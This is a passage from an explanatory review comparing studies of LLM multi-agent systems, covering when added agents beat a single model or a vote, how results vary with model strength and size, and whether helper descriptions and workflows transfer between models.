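| GPT-4o | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.9 | 9.3 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5 | 33.9 | 35.5 | 38.2 | 35.3 |

All three systems beat the vote with the two strongest models, but none did with GPT-4o. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest a "competency floor", meaning that a model has to be fairly good before a complicated procedure can help it. Their finance results fit this idea, since generated systems brought no significant gains with GPT-4o but a few with the stronger models.

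The idea is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and most of the evidence comes from one benchmark with 168 questions. GPT-4o solved only about eight of them with a vote, so a difference would be hard to detect.

Stronger models don't necessarily work well with other agents either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight widely used models in a setting where an agent lost nothing by helping another, and found that capability did not predict how much they cooperated. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. Neither experiment involved generated specialists, but both weaken the assumption that better models will coordinate better.

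### Do the findings conflict?

Separating a model's general strength from its score on a particular task resolves much of the apparent conflict. GPT-5 is a strong model but solves only about a third of HLE-Maths, so it meets both Jwalapuram and colleagues' condition and Kim and colleagues'. Neither a strong model nor a low score is enough alone. GPT-4o scores far below 45% on the same questions and gains nothing, and GPT-5 gains nothing on GPQA-Diamond, where it scores 87%. Extra agents may help most when a model can handle the individual steps but often fails on the whole problem.

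Both studies use the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. Kim and colleagues' single agents averaged 31.8% on it, while in Jwalapuram and colleagues' tests even GPT-4o scored 64.5% with one chain of thought. Different models can't easily account for the gap, so the two groups must have set up the task differently. The results still fit the rule fairly well, since Kim and colleagues' best team did slightly better than a weak single agent, and the generated systems in Jwalapuram and colleagues' tests did worse than a strong one.

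The two studies also use different baselines. Jwalapuram and colleagues compared their systems with a vote, while Kim and colleagues compared their teams only with a single agent given a longer run. Some of the smaller gains that Kim and colleagues found might disappear if the teams were compared with a vote.

The losses Yang and Shi report contradict the advice to add agents whenever a single agent scores below 45%. They may still be consistent with Kim and colleagues' broader finding about divisible tasks. A customer-service conversation is hard to divide up in advance because the agent doesn't know what the customer will say next, which makes it more like PlanCraft than financial research.

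Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold predicts EvoAgent's results poorly. In Fu and colleagues' tests, EvoAgent brought a large gain on BIG-Bench Hard, where the single agent already scored well above 45%, and none on GAIA, where the single agent scored below it. Kim and colleagues would not apply their rule to BIG-Bench Hard, because it needs no interaction with an environment. GAIA does need such interaction, but the gain the rule predicts there did not appear.

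### Small models and recent ones

The evidence on small open models is mostly discouraging. Mistral-7B got worse at travel planning with EvoAgent. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost accuracy with every agent added, while models about ten times larger usually gained accuracy at first. Those experiments included two sizes of Qwen2.5, so they come closest here to a controlled size comparison. However, their agents took turns in a conversation instead of having their answers merged.

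Yang and Shi tested two small models from the more recent Qwen3.5 family:

| Model and company | Single agent (%) | Team (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, telecoms | 94.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, shop | 74.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, airline | 79.3 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, shop | 76.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, telecoms | 95.3 | 33.3 |

Only the first row passed the basic checks, and even there the program couldn't read 56% of the orchestrator's plans because they weren't in the required format. The team also ran out of tokens in 63% of those conversations. These losses therefore come mainly from small models failing to follow a complicated procedure. The single-agent scores on telecoms are suspiciously high, above those of every commercial model in the study, and Yang and Shi think the models may have seen the benchmark in training.

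Llama-2-13B is the main counterexample, since EvoAgent improved its scores on all three language tasks. A small model may be able to follow a short, simple procedure even if it can't run a team with JSON plans and token accounts.

Tests on recent models are scarce. Yang and Shi used Gemini 3 Flash as well as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the Gemini 3 Flash team lost by 25 to 81 points. Ruan and colleagues found large gains with Gemini 3 Flash in AOrchestra, on tasks that an orchestrator could hand out piece by piece. So the result depends heavily on the task and the design, even when the model stays the same. Kim and colleagues checked their formula on newer models that they had not used to fit it. Its predictions for teams were off by 6.1 points on average, but the check covered only BrowseComp-Plus.

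None of these tests used EvoAgent. The newest models in the EvoAgent results described earlier, such as Qwen3-Coder-480B, date from 2025. It is not yet known whether EvoAgent's helpers still add anything to a 2026 model.

### Moving helpers from one model to another

If good helper descriptions worked with any model, a strong model could write them once for a cheaper model to use. EvoAgent's results can't show whether they do, because the same model writes the descriptions, plays the helpers and merges the answers, so replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 changes all three at once. A simple test, which Yuan and colleagues did not run, would be to give GPT-4's descriptions to GPT-3.5 helpers and GPT-3.5's descriptions to GPT-4 helpers, then compare both with the original pairings.

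Jwalapuram and colleagues unintentionally ran something close to such a test. GPT-5 wrote the expert descriptions for DyLAN, and the researchers used the same descriptions with all four models. With GPT-4o, DyLAN scored below the vote on all five tasks, including the finance task. It beat the vote on two tasks with GPT-5 and on two with GPT-OSS-120B. Descriptions from a stronger model were evidently not enough to lift DyLAN above the vote with GPT-4o. The task analysis in EvoAgent's descriptions, which DyLAN's lack, might transfer better.

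Whole workflows also transfer unevenly between models. The researchers' hand-designed system for the finance task helped GPT-5 a lot but barely helped GPT-4o, which kept making mistakes when looking up prices and doing the sums. No way of dividing the work could fix those mistakes.

Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models within one team on BrowseComp-Plus. In centralised teams from all three companies, a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents did better than a strong orchestrator with weak ones. With Anthropic's models, the weak orchestrator and strong sub-agents scored 42%, while a team of only strong models scored 32%. The mixed team's lead was unusual. Across 13 mixed teams from the same and different companies, the centralised ones averaged 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model, while the decentralised ones averaged two points above. In AOrchestra,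 too, the gains were much smaller when Gemini 3 Flash directed sub-agents running on DeepSeek or Claude models than when it directed copies of itself. These results suggest that a buyer with one strong model and one cheap one would do better to spend on the sub-agents before the orchestrator.
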